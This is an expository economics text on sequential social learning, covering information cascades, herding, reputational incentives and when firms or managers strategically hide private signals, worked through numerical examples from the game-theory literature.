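# Strategic information leakage in sequential social learning

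## How people learn from earlier choices, and what the standard model leaves out

In sequential social learning, people or firms face the same decision one after another and learn from the choices of those who went before. A shopper checks how many others have bought a product. A diner who knows neither of two restaurants picks the fuller one. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives the example of patients waiting for a transplant who refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them. In each case, the person choosing later treats an earlier choice as evidence of what the person who made it knew.

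When a person's choice informs onlookers, it reveals something she may want to keep private. If she knows that others are watching, she may act against her own evidence, or wait, so that they cannot work out what she believes. Economists call it leakage when her action, or her failure to act, changes observers' beliefs by revealing what she privately knows. We begin with a model in which leakage occurs all the time and nobody has a reason to prevent it.

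### The standard model

The literature began with two papers written independently, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Smith and Sørensen's *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000) extended the analysis to agents whose preferences differ.

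In the simplest form of the model, agents each choose once, in a fixed order, whether to adopt or reject a product or project. Adopting is right if an unknown state is High, and rejecting is right if it is Low. The two states are equally likely. Before choosing, each agent sees every earlier action and receives a private signal, a piece of evidence about the state that only she sees. She earns 1 if her action is right and 0 if it is not. All signals are equally accurate and, given the state, independent of one another. Everyone knows these rules and knows that everyone else reasons correctly from them.

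Two beliefs need separate names. An agent's private belief is the probability she would give to High from her own signal alone. The social belief is the probability that an outsider would give to High after seeing only the actions so far. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them, and the combination is easiest to follow in log-odds. The odds of High are the probability of High divided by the probability of Low, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so that zero means an even chance and a positive number favours High. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the relative likelihood of each new piece of evidence under the two states. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

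agent's log-odds = social log-odds + private log-odds

The agent adopts if the sum is positive and rejects if it is negative. (If the two states are not equally likely at the outset, the starting odds count once, on the social side.)

### The first three movers

Suppose each signal is right 70 per cent of the time. A high signal then adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the log-odds, and a low signal subtracts the same amount, so one high and one low signal cancel out. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call the first three movers Ann, Bob and Carol, and assume that an agent with even odds follows her own signal. The table shows the case in which Ann adopts and then Bob does too.

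| Mover | Earlier choices | Own signal | Log-odds of High | Probability of High | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | none | high | 0.85 | 0.70 | adopt |
| Ann | none | low | −0.85 | 0.30 | reject |
| Bob | adopt | high | 1.69 | 0.84 | adopt |
| Bob | adopt | low | 0 | 0.50 | reject |
| Carol | adopt, adopt | high | 2.54 | 0.93 | adopt |
| Carol | adopt, adopt | low | 0.85 | 0.70 | adopt |

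Ann has only her own signal to go on, so her choice reveals it. Bob can therefore count her signal along with his own. If Ann adopted and Bob also has a high signal, he adopts. If his signal is low, the two cancel and he rejects, so his choice also reveals his signal. Carol, seeing two adoptions, knows both signals were high. A low signal of her own would offset only one of them, so she adopts whatever her signal is.

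Carol is in an information cascade, meaning that her best action no longer depends on her private signal, so her choice reveals nothing about that signal. The fourth mover therefore faces the same problem she did and adopts too, as does everyone after him. The social belief stays at 0.84 however long the line grows. If Ann and Bob had chosen differently from each other, their signals would have cancelled out and Carol would have been in Ann's position. Each new pair of movers has a 58 per cent chance of agreeing and starting a cascade, so on average only about three and a half people act on their own evidence before one begins.

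The order in which signals arrive can affect people's choices more than the combined evidence does. In Banerjee's example, a hundred diners choose between restaurants A and B, and the initial odds are 51 to 49 that A is better. Ninety-nine diners have private signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first diner's, so she follows the initial odds and chooses A. Everyone after her does the same, even though the diners' combined signals are nearly conclusive evidence that B is better.

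If no private signal can shift the log-odds by more than a fixed amount, a cascade begins once the social log-odds pass that amount in either direction, because no private signal can then outweigh them. If some rare agents receive arbitrarily strong evidence, one of them will eventually break with a mistaken crowd. In the 1996 working-paper version of their article, Smith and Sørensen showed that wrong herds can arise only when signal strength has a ceiling. They also distinguished cascades from herds, in which everyone acts alike from some point on. A herd must eventually form in their model. It can do so without a cascade, because agents may keep following the crowd while remaining open to a signal strong enough to change their action. Without a ceiling, people do reach the right action, but Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz showed in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning* (2017)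 that they do so more slowly than if they could see one another's signals.

The two-state model gives simpler results than its extensions. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) constructs a three-state case in which the same signals and payoffs lead society to the right action from some starting beliefs but allow a wrong herd from others. With two states and finitely many actions, the starting belief makes no such difference as long as it rules out neither state. Smith and Sørensen found that when agents have different tastes, beliefs can settle at a point where agents of each type keep splitting between two actions and nobody learns anything decisive from the record of choices.

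### What observation gains and what it wastes

Watching others helps agents choose correctly. In the running example, an agent who could see nobody would be right 70 per cent of the time. Bob does no better, because he ends up following his own signal in every case, but Carol is right 78 per cent of the time and an agent far down the line 84 per cent. If agents could see all earlier signals, and not just the actions, they would eventually become almost certain of the state, so seeing only the actions gives a little under half of the possible improvement.

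The rest is wasted because agents ignore the value of their actions to those who come later. For example, if Ann has adopted and Bob draws a low signal, his odds are even, so he loses nothing by going either way. If he and others in his position follow their signals, late movers are right 84 per cent of the time. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues had such agents toss a coin instead, which lowers the figure to 75 per cent because Carol can no longer infer Bob's signal from his choice. Banerjee called this loss to successors the "herd externality".

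Giving everyone better evidence does not always solve the problem. In *Value of Information in Social Learning*, Sato and Shimizu (2026) proved that more accurate private signals can leave some agents worse off. What an agent learns from her predecessors depends on how their actions group their signals, and this grouping can become less informative as the signals become more accurate. They found that this almost never happens with two signals and two actions, as in the running example.

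*Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* (Smith, Sørensen and Tian, 2021) uses a small example to show how agents would act if they cared about their successors. A professor writes either a high-brow or a low-brow paper, not knowing which the profession will reward. A student with his own signal then faces the same choice. The strongest possible signal in favour of high-brow work doubles the odds that it will be rewarded. A professor who cares only about his own success therefore ignores his signal whenever the initial probability is below one third. At one third the odds are one to two, and doubling them only makes them even. A professor who cares only about the student keeps using his signal until the probability falls to one fifth. There the odds are one to four, and his strongest signal raises them to one to two, where the student's own signal begins to count.

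Between one fifth and one third, the altruistic professor sometimes writes a paper he expects to fail, because writing it tells the student something. The selfish professor takes what economists call the myopic action, the one that is best for him now, ignoring what others will infer from it. The altruist's departure from that action is a distortion, a choice made to change what observers infer, and it reveals more than the myopic action would. Smith and colleagues show that some cascades remain even when a planner weighs the future heavily, because at some point what successors would learn no longer justifies the mistake.

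### Why nobody hides anything

In the standard model, agents neither teach nor conceal because, as Sato and Shimizu formally state, an agent's payoff depends only on her own action and the state. If Ann has a high signal, adopting gives her a 0.7 chance of earning 1, while rejecting to mislead the people behind her gives her a 0.3 chance. Misleading them would lower her expected payoff by 0.4 and gain her nothing, because Bob's and Carol's choices don't affect her payoff. Bikhchandani and colleagues likewise concluded in 1992 that no player in the line has an incentive to make an unexpected move in order to influence a later one.

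Suppose now that Ann is a firm, Carol is a competitor, and Ann loses k whenever Carol chooses correctly, with everything else unchanged. If Carol assumes that Ann's choice is honest, Ann's false rejection lowers Carol's chance of choosing correctly from 78 to 62 per cent. Deception then gains Ann about 0.17 times k but still loses her 0.4, so she benefits from it only if k exceeds roughly 2.4.

The standard model leaves out that calculation because of two assumptions: no later choice affects an earlier mover's payoff, and each agent moves only once, at a time she does not choose. Dropping either assumption can give agents a motive to hide their information.

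People who care about later choices may want either to reveal their information or to conceal it. Ali and Kartik (2011), in *Herding with Collective Preferences*, study agents who all want one another to choose correctly, such as voters in a sequence of primaries or early donors to a charity whose gifts others will notice. These agents look ahead, as Ann the competitor does, but they want to pass information on. One of them might even choose against the apparent favourite to stop a herd from forming too soon. Yet Ali and Kartik prove that, under fairly restrictive conditions on payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which everyone behaves as in the standard model, each choosing as if only her own action counted. Each agent does so only because she expects those who follow to do the same. An agent who cares what others do therefore has a reason to conceal her information only if their being better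 informed would hurt her.

The standard model also assumes that each agent acts only once, at a fixed time. Banerjee's rules explicitly prevent the first person from delaying her decision. An agent who acts again will meet people who have already learned from her first action. For example, a trader who wants to buy more shares may find that her first purchase has pushed up the price. Her later earnings therefore depend on what observers believe after her first action, even if she doesn't care about their welfare. An agent who can choose when to act may wait either to learn from others or to keep them from learning from her, but waiting also reveals information. If people with good news tend to invest early, those who see her wait will suspect that her news is bad.

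### Equilibrium, separating and pooling

The calculation showing that Ann would gain by deceiving Carol assumed that Carol trusted her. If Carol knew that Ann benefited from Carol's mistakes, she would discount Ann's actions, and if she discounted them entirely, Ann would have no reason to deceive her. Ann's best action and Carol's best interpretation of it therefore depend on each other.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the solution concept that Bikhchandani and colleagues adopted in 1992, specifies strategies and beliefs together. Each agent's strategy must be a best reply at every point in the game, given her beliefs there, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In the running example, Ann follows her signal, Bob infers from her adoption that her signal was high, and neither could do better by behaving differently.

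Bayes' rule does not always apply. In an adoption cascade, no signal would lead Carol to reject. If she rejects anyway, the next mover has seen an event that has zero probability in equilibrium, and Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe. The 1992 paper assumes that observers keep the beliefs they would have held had she adopted. This assumption matters little in the standard model, where Carol gains nothing from their opinion. When an agent does benefit from what others infer, the beliefs that follow an unexpected move can determine which equilibria exist.

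Play is separating if an agent acts differently on each signal, as Ann does when she adopts on a high signal and rejects on a low one. An observer can then work out her signal from her action. Play is pooling if the agent acts the same way on every signal, as Carol does when she adopts whether her signal is high or low, so an observer learns nothing about her signal. Many cases lie in between, since an agent with ten possible signals and two possible actions must take the same action on some of them.

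Carol pools because the two earlier adoptions outweigh any signal she could have received. Pooling hides her signal, but that isn't her aim, and she would adopt even if she were last in line. A firm that launches its product regardless of its market research, so that a rival can learn nothing from the launch, produces the same uniform record. But the firm would act on its research if the rival could no longer see the launch.

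## Deciding whether an agent has a reason to hide what it believes

Hiding and herding can look the same to an observer, so an analyst looking for a motive to hide has to start from the payoffs and can do so in five steps.

1. Identify everyone who will see the agent act or fail to act.
2. Ask whether anything those observers do next changes the agent's own payoff. If nothing does, the agent takes its myopic action and the test ends.
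3. Write the agent's total payoff as its current payoff plus its continuation value, which is what it expects to earn from the rest of the game as a function of what observers now believe.
4. Compare the continuation value at the current social belief with its average over the beliefs that a revealing action would produce.
5. For each signal the agent might hold, check whether it would gain by acting as if it held a different one.

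Step 2 concerns only observers. Song (2015), in *Social Learning with Coordination Motives*, studies groups of consumers choosing between two smartphones, where each consumer gains when others in her group pick the same one. The members of a group share a single signal, so they have nothing to hide from one another, and the later groups who learn from their choices cannot affect their payoffs. The test therefore ends at step 2, even though payoffs depend heavily on what others do. The wish to conform can even help later groups. Song finds that, with large enough groups, there is an equilibrium in which past choices eventually reveal the truth, even if signals have limited strength. In other equilibria, group size makes no such difference.

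Step 4 comes down to one expression. Let V be the continuation value and b the current social belief:

value of concealing = V(b) − [Pr(high signal) × V(b after high) + Pr(low signal) × V(b after low)]

If the result is positive, the agent does better on average when observers learn nothing. The comparison is this simple because an agent cannot mislead observers on average if they understand its strategy. Bayes' rule makes the average of their possible later beliefs equal to their current belief and, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), places no other restriction on those beliefs. The agent can only affect how widely the beliefs spread around that average, so its preference depends on how V curves. If V is concave (bends downwards), spreading beliefs out lowers the average of V and the agent prefers to conceal. If V is convex, the agent prefers to reveal, and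 if V is a straight line, it is indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general theorem, which finds the best way to reveal only part of the information, becomes useful when the same opponent keeps watching.

### A worked example

Suppose the states H and L are equally likely and an actor has a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. The actor chooses H or L and earns g if its choice matches the state. It also owns a business whose value falls from 1 to 0.5 if a rival enters the market. The rival sees the actor's choice but not its signal. The rival's expected payoff from entering is the probability it assigns to H minus 0.6, and staying out earns it nothing, so it enters only if that probability exceeds 0.6.

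The rival is an observer whose response matters, so the test continues past step 2. At the current social belief of 0.5, the rival stays out and the continuation value is 1. A revealing action would move the belief to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The rival enters at 0.8, which makes the business worth 0.5, and stays out at 0.2, which keeps it worth 1. Revealing therefore gives an expected value of 0.75, so concealment is worth 0.25 to the actor.

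In game theory, an agent's type is what it privately knows, so the actor has two types, one for each signal. The table gives each type's payoff from each action when the rival enters after H and stays out after L.

| Signal | Action | Chance of matching | Total payoff | If g = 0.5 | If g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | H | 0.8 | 0.8g + 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| high | L | 0.2 | 0.2g + 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
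| low | H | 0.2 | 0.2g + 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| low | L | 0.8 | 0.8g + 1 | 1.40 | 1.80 |

The low type has no conflict, since L is both its myopic action and the one that keeps the rival out. The high type must choose between its myopic action, H, and keeping the rival out with L. It prefers H if 0.8g + 0.5 exceeds 0.2g + 1, which requires g > 5/6. Above that value, play is separating, so each type follows its signal and the rival enters after seeing H. Below it, both types choose L. The rival's belief then stays at 0.5 after L, and it still stays out.

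Both types choosing L is an equilibrium only if seeing H would convince the rival to enter. The low type would lose by choosing H however the rival responded, whereas the high type would gain if the rival stayed out, so the rival has good reason to infer a high signal from an unexpected H. The same reasoning rules out another equilibrium, in which both types choose H because the rival would take an unexpected L as evidence of a high signal.

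The hidden-action benchmark is the same game with the action unobserved. Comparing the actor's payoffs in the two games shows how much it loses by being observed. At g = 0.5, the observed actor always chooses L, so the rival learns nothing by watching. The actor is right half the time and earns 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Unobserved, it would follow its signal and earn 0.40 + 1 = 1.40. The rival stays out and earns nothing in both cases, so the whole loss of 0.15 comes from the actor choosing wrongly more often.

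Hiding lowers the actor's payoff by 0.3g, which reaches 0.25 at g = 5/6. At that point the actor reveals its signal instead. For any higher g, being observed still lowers its payoff by 0.25, but the loss now comes from the rival entering half the time. The rival gains an average of 0.1 from what it learns.

### When the average and the individual incentives disagree

The comparison in step 4 describes what the actor would want before its signal arrives. The actor chooses its action after seeing the signal, when its interests may have changed. In the example, checking its interests before and after the signal favours concealment both times, but small changes to the payoffs can make the two checks give different results.

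Suppose the business is worth 1 minus the rival's belief in H, perhaps because a more confident rival builds a larger plant. The continuation value is now linear in that belief. It is 0.5 at the current belief and averages 0.5 over the beliefs 0.8 and 0.2, so step 4 gives no reason to hide. Yet the high type's business is worth 0.2 if the rival identifies it and 0.8 if the rival takes it for the low type. By imitating the low type it would gain 0.6 and lose 0.6g, so full honesty cannot be sustained when g is below 1. When g is below 0.5, both types always choose L, provided the rival takes an unexpected H as a sign of a high signal. The actor then earns 0.3g less on average than it would by following its signal, with no offsetting benefit. It would therefore be willing to promise honesty before seeing its signal, but would break the promise after a high one.

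The two checks can also disagree, because an actor can benefit from being observed and still have a reason to distort its choice. In the original business example, suppose the rival starts with a belief of 0.7 in H, so that it will enter unless something changes its mind. A low signal, if revealed, would lower its belief to 0.37 and keep it out. Revealing the signal raises the average continuation value from 0.50 to 0.69, so the actor would like the rival to be well informed. But at g = 0.5, the high type could gain 0.5 by passing for the low type while giving up only 0.40. If it always did so, L would reveal nothing about the signal and the rival would enter anyway. In equilibrium, the high type therefore chooses L about 47 per cent of the time. This leaves the rival indifferent after seeing L, and it then enters 19 per cent of the time. The actor earns 1.05 on average, compared with 0.90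 if unobserved and 1.09 if it could commit to honesty.

A binding promise can also change what an agent achieves when sending a message does not directly lower its payoff. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) measures the value of such a promise as the gap between two curves drawn over the sender's continuation value. One curve shows the most the sender could gain by committing to a rule for revealing information, and the other shows the most it can gain without committing, when it must be willing to send each message at the time.

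An agent may behave differently when observed because she wants to inform her successors rather than hide from them. If she cares about them, her continuation value is convex, because they do better on average when they know more. Smith and colleagues found that, under a common condition on signals, an efficient agent leans further against an action the more the social belief favours it, since the unpopular action is then more informative. *Altruistic Observational Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2016) tested for such a motive in the laboratory with two parallel sequences of participants, with only one sequence's actions visible to later participants. When the monetary incentive to herd was moderately weak, observed participants contradicted their own signals significantly less often than unobserved ones. A firm hiding its beliefs from a rival would contradict its signals more often when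 observed.

### Rivals and prices

*Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2003), a review, covers payoff and reputational interactions alongside social learning. Sorting cases by what the observers do next helps identify a motive to hide, because their response determines what the agent wants them to believe.

In the simplest case, the observers are rivals who enter a market or imitate a product when they think doing so is profitable. This reduces the earnings of the firm that was there first, so that firm, like the actor in the example, wants rivals to think the opportunity is poor.

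Prices can give an agent two reasons to hide what she believes. A trader who plans to buy more shares wants other traders to underrate what she knows, so that the price stays low. A manager who cares about her firm's current share price wants investors to approve of her latest decision. Brandenburger and Polak's *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* shows that such a manager may do what investors think she should, even when her own better information favors a different decision.

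To see why, suppose the market gives a project a 70 per cent chance of being the right choice, and the manager's signal is right 80 per cent of the time. The firm will be worth 1 if she chooses correctly and nothing if she does not. If investors trusted her to follow her signal, they would value the firm at 0.90 after she accepted the project and at 0.63 after she declined it. Because she cares only about the share price, she would accept it on either signal. Investors who understand this learn nothing from her acceptance and value the firm at 0.70. She still does better by accepting, since they would infer from a refusal that her signal was against the project. She is therefore right 70 per cent of the time, when following her signal would have made her right 80 per cent of the time. According to Brandenburger and Polak, the market's initial belief can still determine what firms choose even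 when arbitrarily many informed firms face a similar decision. Information is then used strictly less efficiently than when profit-maximising firms herd.

### Judges of ability

Other observers use an agent's decisions to judge how good she is at making them. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers concerned about their reputation in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information, which is known as reputational herding.

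In this model, manager A decides whether to invest, and manager B decides after seeing A's choice. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which she is. Each receives a signal that is informative if she is smart and noise if she is dumb. Employers in the labour market see both decisions, later see whether the investment was profitable, and revise their opinion of each manager. The managers care only about that opinion.

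Suppose half of managers are smart, a smart manager's signal is right 90 per cent of the time, and a dumb manager's is right half the time. A manager who does not know her own type then has a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the market expects her to follow it, a correct decision raises the probability that she is smart from 0.50 to 0.64 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.17, so she wants above all to be right.

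Suppose the investment initially has a 60 per cent chance of being profitable and all signals are independent given the state. A receives a good signal and invests, which raises that chance to 78 per cent. B then receives a bad signal, which brings it back to 60 per cent. If the market expected B to follow her signal, her expected reputation would be 0.45 from investing and 0.36 from declining, so she would invest. The market understands this and learns nothing from her investment. If a profitable project returns 1 and an unprofitable one loses 2, B is investing her employer's money at an expected loss of 0.2.

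Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required smart managers' errors to be correlated. If smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, contradicting A suggests that one of the two is dumb, while being wrong together lets them share the blame. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that correlation was required only because Scharfstein and Stein had assumed that a manager's signal by itself tells her nothing about her ability. In the numerical example, this assumption holds only if the investment starts with exactly an even chance of being profitable. A's good signal and B's bad one then cancel out, so B is indifferent until correlation gives her a reason to imitate A. With any other starting chance, herding eventually occurs without correlation.

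Reputational herding shows why step 5 is necessary. B's reputation is the probability the market assigns to her being smart. By Bayes' rule, the average of her possible later reputations equals her current one, so before her signal arrives, her expected reputation is 0.50 whether managers reveal their signals or conceal them. Managers as a group gain nothing by herding, and their employers lose. But if B receives a bad signal, she would still rather be taken for a manager with a good one.

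B's incentive changes if she knows something about her own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider managers who privately learn whether they are promising when the investment starts with an even chance of success. With half of managers smart and the other numbers as before, B hides a contrary signal unless promising managers have at least a 60 per cent chance of being smart. If smart managers always receive the same signal, the figure rises to 67 per cent. Once promising managers are confident enough to contradict A, some unpromising ones also do so to resemble them. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this "antiherding", and it wastes information in the opposite direction from herding.

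Reputation can also affect when people act. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who delay abandoning failing projects because giving up early would reflect badly on them. They delay to influence what others infer about them, not to learn from others. When a public shock forces a few managers to abandon their projects regardless of ability, many others abandon theirs at the same time, since observers cannot easily tell who had no choice. The chance to blend in this way gives managers another reason to keep failing projects going until a shock arrives.

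### Observers who have something to teach

An agent may also have a reason to influence what observers believe, even if nothing they do affects her directly, because she will learn from their next actions. *Strategic Observational Learning* (Migrow, 2023) studies two players who simultaneously choose +1 or −1 in every period. The state is an unknown number, positive or negative. In each period, a player earns that number if she chooses +1 and its negative if she chooses −1, but she sees no payoffs until the game ends. Each player receives one private signal at the start and can learn about the other player's signal only from that player's choices.

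Migrow proves that if positive and negative states are mirror images and both players' signals have the same statistical properties, myopic play is an equilibrium however patient the players are. In that equilibrium, neither player gains by giving up current payoff to draw out more information.

Suppose the players have disagreed so far and A now leans towards +1, but considers choosing −1 to see how B reacts. If B chooses +1, A learns that the two signals together favour +1. She would have learned this anyway, so she has given up current payoff for nothing. If B also chooses −1, B thinks they agree and repeats −1 from then on, revealing nothing more even though A might have wanted to keep learning. A could surprise B by switching back, but this does not help her under either of the two rules Migrow considers for B's response. B either ignores the switch or returns to her earlier belief,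 which puts A where she would have been a period earlier had she been honest.

Honest agreement also ends the exchange, but by then the players have nothing useful left to learn. With probability one, they eventually agree on the action they would have chosen had they seen both signals. Migrow shows that myopic play is the only equilibrium among symmetric strategies with a single cut-off in each period, or with the simplest kind of double cut-off. It is not known whether more elaborate strategies could support other equilibria.

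The result depends on symmetry. If one player's signal is more precise than the other's, for example, their cut-offs will generally not mirror each other, and they may agree before they have learned everything useful. A player whose signal lies very close to her cut-off loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong action once, and doing so can prolong a disagreement in which the other player keeps revealing the strength of his evidence. Migrow proves that in an infinitely long asymmetric game some player can always gain from such a deviation, so myopic play is never an equilibrium for players who value the future at all. The more similar the players are, the longer they must wait for the benefit, and in a finite game between sufficiently similar players myopic play remains an equilibrium.

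These players distort their actions in order to learn, which misleads the others about their signals. The test in step 4 still applies, but V now depends on both what the observer's next action will be and how much it will reveal.

### Buying disclosure with disclosure

Sometimes each player holds information that is useful only to the other. *Strategic Information Exchange* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2018) begins with two biased coins, each of which lands on one side two thirds of the time. Both coins are tossed once. Each of two players sees only the other's coin and must repeatedly guess how her own landed, earning 1 for every correct guess. They cannot talk, and they do not learn whether their guesses were right.

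A player who always guesses the likelier side earns two thirds on average. She can tell the other player something only by letting her guesses depend on the other's coin, which means sometimes making a guess she expects to be wrong. She will do this only if she expects useful information in return. The players cannot reveal everything in the first period, because a player who has learned her own coin no longer has a reason to make such guesses in exchange for the other's help.

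With a fixed final period, the players exchange no information. Neither player will accept a lower payoff to disclose anything in the last period, so neither has a reason to do so in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Each player earns two thirds, and each stays silent even though the other's knowing more would not harm her. An analyst who saw only their uninformative guesses might wrongly conclude that they had a reason to hide their beliefs.

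Without a final period, the players can trade information gradually. Suppose they value next period's payoff at 0.9 of this period's. In one equilibrium, player 1 first makes her less likely guess 6 per cent of the time if player 2's coin landed on its likelier side, and 25 per cent of the time if it did not. After that guess, player 2's belief that her own coin landed on its likelier side falls from two thirds to one third, and she then randomises in the same way. If player 1 makes her likelier guess instead, player 2's belief rises to 0.71 and the exchange ends for good. Player 1 still earns two thirds on average, since what she may learn exactly offsets what she loses by making the less likely guess, and player 2 earns 0.70.

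Patient players can do much better. Rosenberg and colleagues prove that very patient players can achieve almost any pair of average payoffs between two thirds and 1 in equilibrium. The payoff a player loses by making an unlikely guess does not depend on how much the other player learns from it, so the players can disclose most of their information early. They then use small later disclosures to compensate each other for their losses.

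The theorem assumes that the two players' states are independent. When the states are related, a player's guess about her own state can also inform the other player about hers, and honest guessing may no longer be an equilibrium. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, one type of player 1 would be right two thirds of the time by guessing honestly, but her guess would lead player 2 to make the same choice whichever signal player 2 had received. If player 1 instead guesses against her belief in the first period, player 2 misreads player 1's signal and makes a second-period choice that reveals player 2's signal. The lie lowers player 1's chance of being right in the first period from two thirds to one third, but from the third period on she is always right. She gains by lying if she values each period at more than about 0.62 times the one before.

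## Solving the case of an informed firm and an imitator

In the earlier example of the actor and the rival, the actor could hide its signal only by choosing the action it thought worse. A firm that can choose when to act can instead wait until its rival no longer has time to copy it. In *First versus Second-Mover Advantage with Information Asymmetry*, Rasmusen and Yoon (2010) work out when a better-informed firm should wait for this reason.

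### Two markets and one signal

Two firms must each enter one of two markets, North or South. One market is big and the other small, and before any signal each is equally likely to be the big one. The informed firm has a private signal that identifies the big market correctly with probability p. The uninformed firm has no signal but knows p. At the first of two entry dates, each firm enters North, enters South or waits, without knowing the other's choice. A firm that waits sees whether and where the other entered, and must enter at the second date. Firms earn profits only after the second date, so a follower can learn from the leader's choice but not from its results.

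A firm alone in the big market earns y, and a firm alone in the small one earns x, which is less than y. If both enter the same market, each earns a fraction α of what a lone firm would earn there. This fraction is larger when competition is softer, for example because the firms' products differ. Rasmusen and Yoon assume that αy exceeds x, so that sharing the big market is better than having the small one alone. Otherwise neither firm would want to imitate the other.

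The motivating case is the competition between Airbus and Boeing in the 1990s. Each had to decide whether to build a large, slow plane for flights between hubs or a smaller, faster one for direct routes, and whether to wait and see what the other was designing.

Suppose the uninformed firm has seen the informed firm enter North and concludes that its signal favoured North. If the uninformed firm follows, it earns αy when the signal is right and αx when it is wrong. If it goes South, it earns x when the signal is right and y when it is wrong. It therefore imitates if

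α[py + (1 − p)x] ≥ px + (1 − p)y

Collecting the terms in p gives the accuracy at which imitation begins to pay:

p̄ = (y − αx) / ((y − x)(1 + α))

The threshold falls as the big market grows or competition softens, and rises as the small market becomes more valuable. The same threshold applies to the informed firm when it moves second and its rival is already in the market its signal favours, because it faces the same comparison.

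With x = 1, y = 3 and α = 0.5, p̄ is 2.5/3, or about 0.83.

### Each order of moves

At p = 0.9, a lone firm would expect to earn 2.8 in the market the signal favours and 1.2 in the other. If the informed firm enters first, its rival copies it and each earns half of 2.8, or 1.4.

If the uninformed firm enters first, it has to guess which market is better. The informed firm then follows its signal regardless of which market its rival chose. It has the better market to itself half the time and shares it the other half, so it earns 2.1 on average. The uninformed firm earns 1.4 when both firms are in the same market and 1.2 when they are not, an average of 1.3. The average payoffs are the same if both firms enter on the same date, since the uninformed firm still has to guess.

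At p = 0.7, the favoured market is worth 2.4 to a lone firm and the other market is worth 1.6. Sharing the favoured market would bring a firm only 1.2, so the second firm to move enters the market the first did not choose.

| Order of entry | Informed, p = 0.9 | Uninformed, p = 0.9 | Informed, p = 0.7 | Uninformed, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed firm first | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Uninformed firm first | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
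| Same date | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

At p = 0.9, joint profit falls from 3.4 in the hidden-action benchmark to 2.8 when the uninformed firm can see the informed firm's choice. The imitator gains only 0.1, while the informed firm loses 0.7. Imitation always puts both firms in the same market, even though the other market would be worth 1.2 to a firm alone in it.

### Why the leader does not randomise

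If the informed firm has to go first, it might try to disguise its signal by sometimes entering the market it thinks is smaller. It would benefit if its rival believed it did this. If it ignored its signal one time in twelve, the rival's confidence in the leader's market would fall from 0.90 to 0.83, and the rival would be willing to enter a different one. The leader would then have its market to itself and earn 2.67 on average, nearly twice what it earns when copied.

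But the leader would not keep to such a plan. The two markets look alike to the rival, so it is equally likely to follow the leader into either one. If the rival follows, the leader earns 1.4 in the market its signal favours and 0.6 in the other. If the rival stays away, the leader earns 2.8 and 1.2. The leader earns more in the favoured market in both cases, so if the rival stopped imitating, the leader would go back to following its signal every time. Because the rival foresees this, it imitates the leader.

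Play is separating whenever the informed firm leads, so the firm can protect its signal only by not leading. Unlike the actor in the entry example, the leader cannot keep its rival away by choosing the wrong action.

### Choosing when to enter

If the firms choose when to enter and p = 0.9, the informed firm earns 1.4 if it enters early while the uninformed firm waits, and 2.1 otherwise, so waiting never hurts it. Waiting never hurts the uninformed firm either, since it earns 1.4 if it waits while the informed firm enters early, and 1.3 otherwise.

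In equilibrium, the informed firm waits until the second and final date so that its rival cannot learn from its choice. The rival would wait if it could learn by doing so, but it has no earlier move to observe, so it earns 1.3 at either date. If it also waits, both firms enter at the second date without having learned anything from each other.

Delay hides the signal completely in this model because a firm whose signal favours North has exactly as much reason to wait as one whose signal favours South. Delay would hide the signal less well if the signal showed how good a market was. Rasmusen and Yoon cite a 1993 result by Mailath in which one firm knows better than its rival whether demand is strong. If the better-informed firm can move first, it always does, because waiting would reveal that it was trying to hide strong demand.

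When the signal is right only 70 per cent of the time, the informed firm no longer fears being copied. Each firm prefers going first to going second, and going second to entering on the same date as the other. In two equilibria, one firm leads and the other takes the empty market, for a joint profit of 4. In a third, each enters early with probability 0.75, so they sometimes enter on the same date, and joint profit falls to 3.5. A firm that waits here does so to avoid crowding, not for reasons of information.

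### When a cost of delay helps

With α = 0.5 and p = 0.9, concealment produces the highest joint profit that any order of moves allows, although the firms would together earn 4 if someone could assign them to separate markets. Rasmusen and Yoon show that concealment reduces joint profit when α exceeds (x + y)/2y, which is two thirds in this example, and the signal is accurate enough. Competition is then so soft that the firms earn most in total when both enter the market the signal favours.

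Suppose α is 0.9. If the uninformed firm imitates, each firm earns 2.52. If the informed firm waits and hides its signal, it earns 2.66 and the uninformed firm earns 1.86, so joint profit falls from 5.04 to 4.52. Since the informed firm gains 0.14 from secrecy and the uninformed firm gains 0.66 from learning, a charge of 0.2 for waiting would make the informed firm enter at once, while the uninformed firm would pay the charge to watch and copy. Joint profit net of the charge would be 4.84.

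Rasmusen and Yoon's general condition leaves out the cost of waiting, and including it can reverse the conclusion. At α = 0.8, imitation raises joint profit by 0.24, but the informed firm leads only if waiting costs at least 0.28. The firms would then be worse off in total unless the waiting cost were returned to them in some form.

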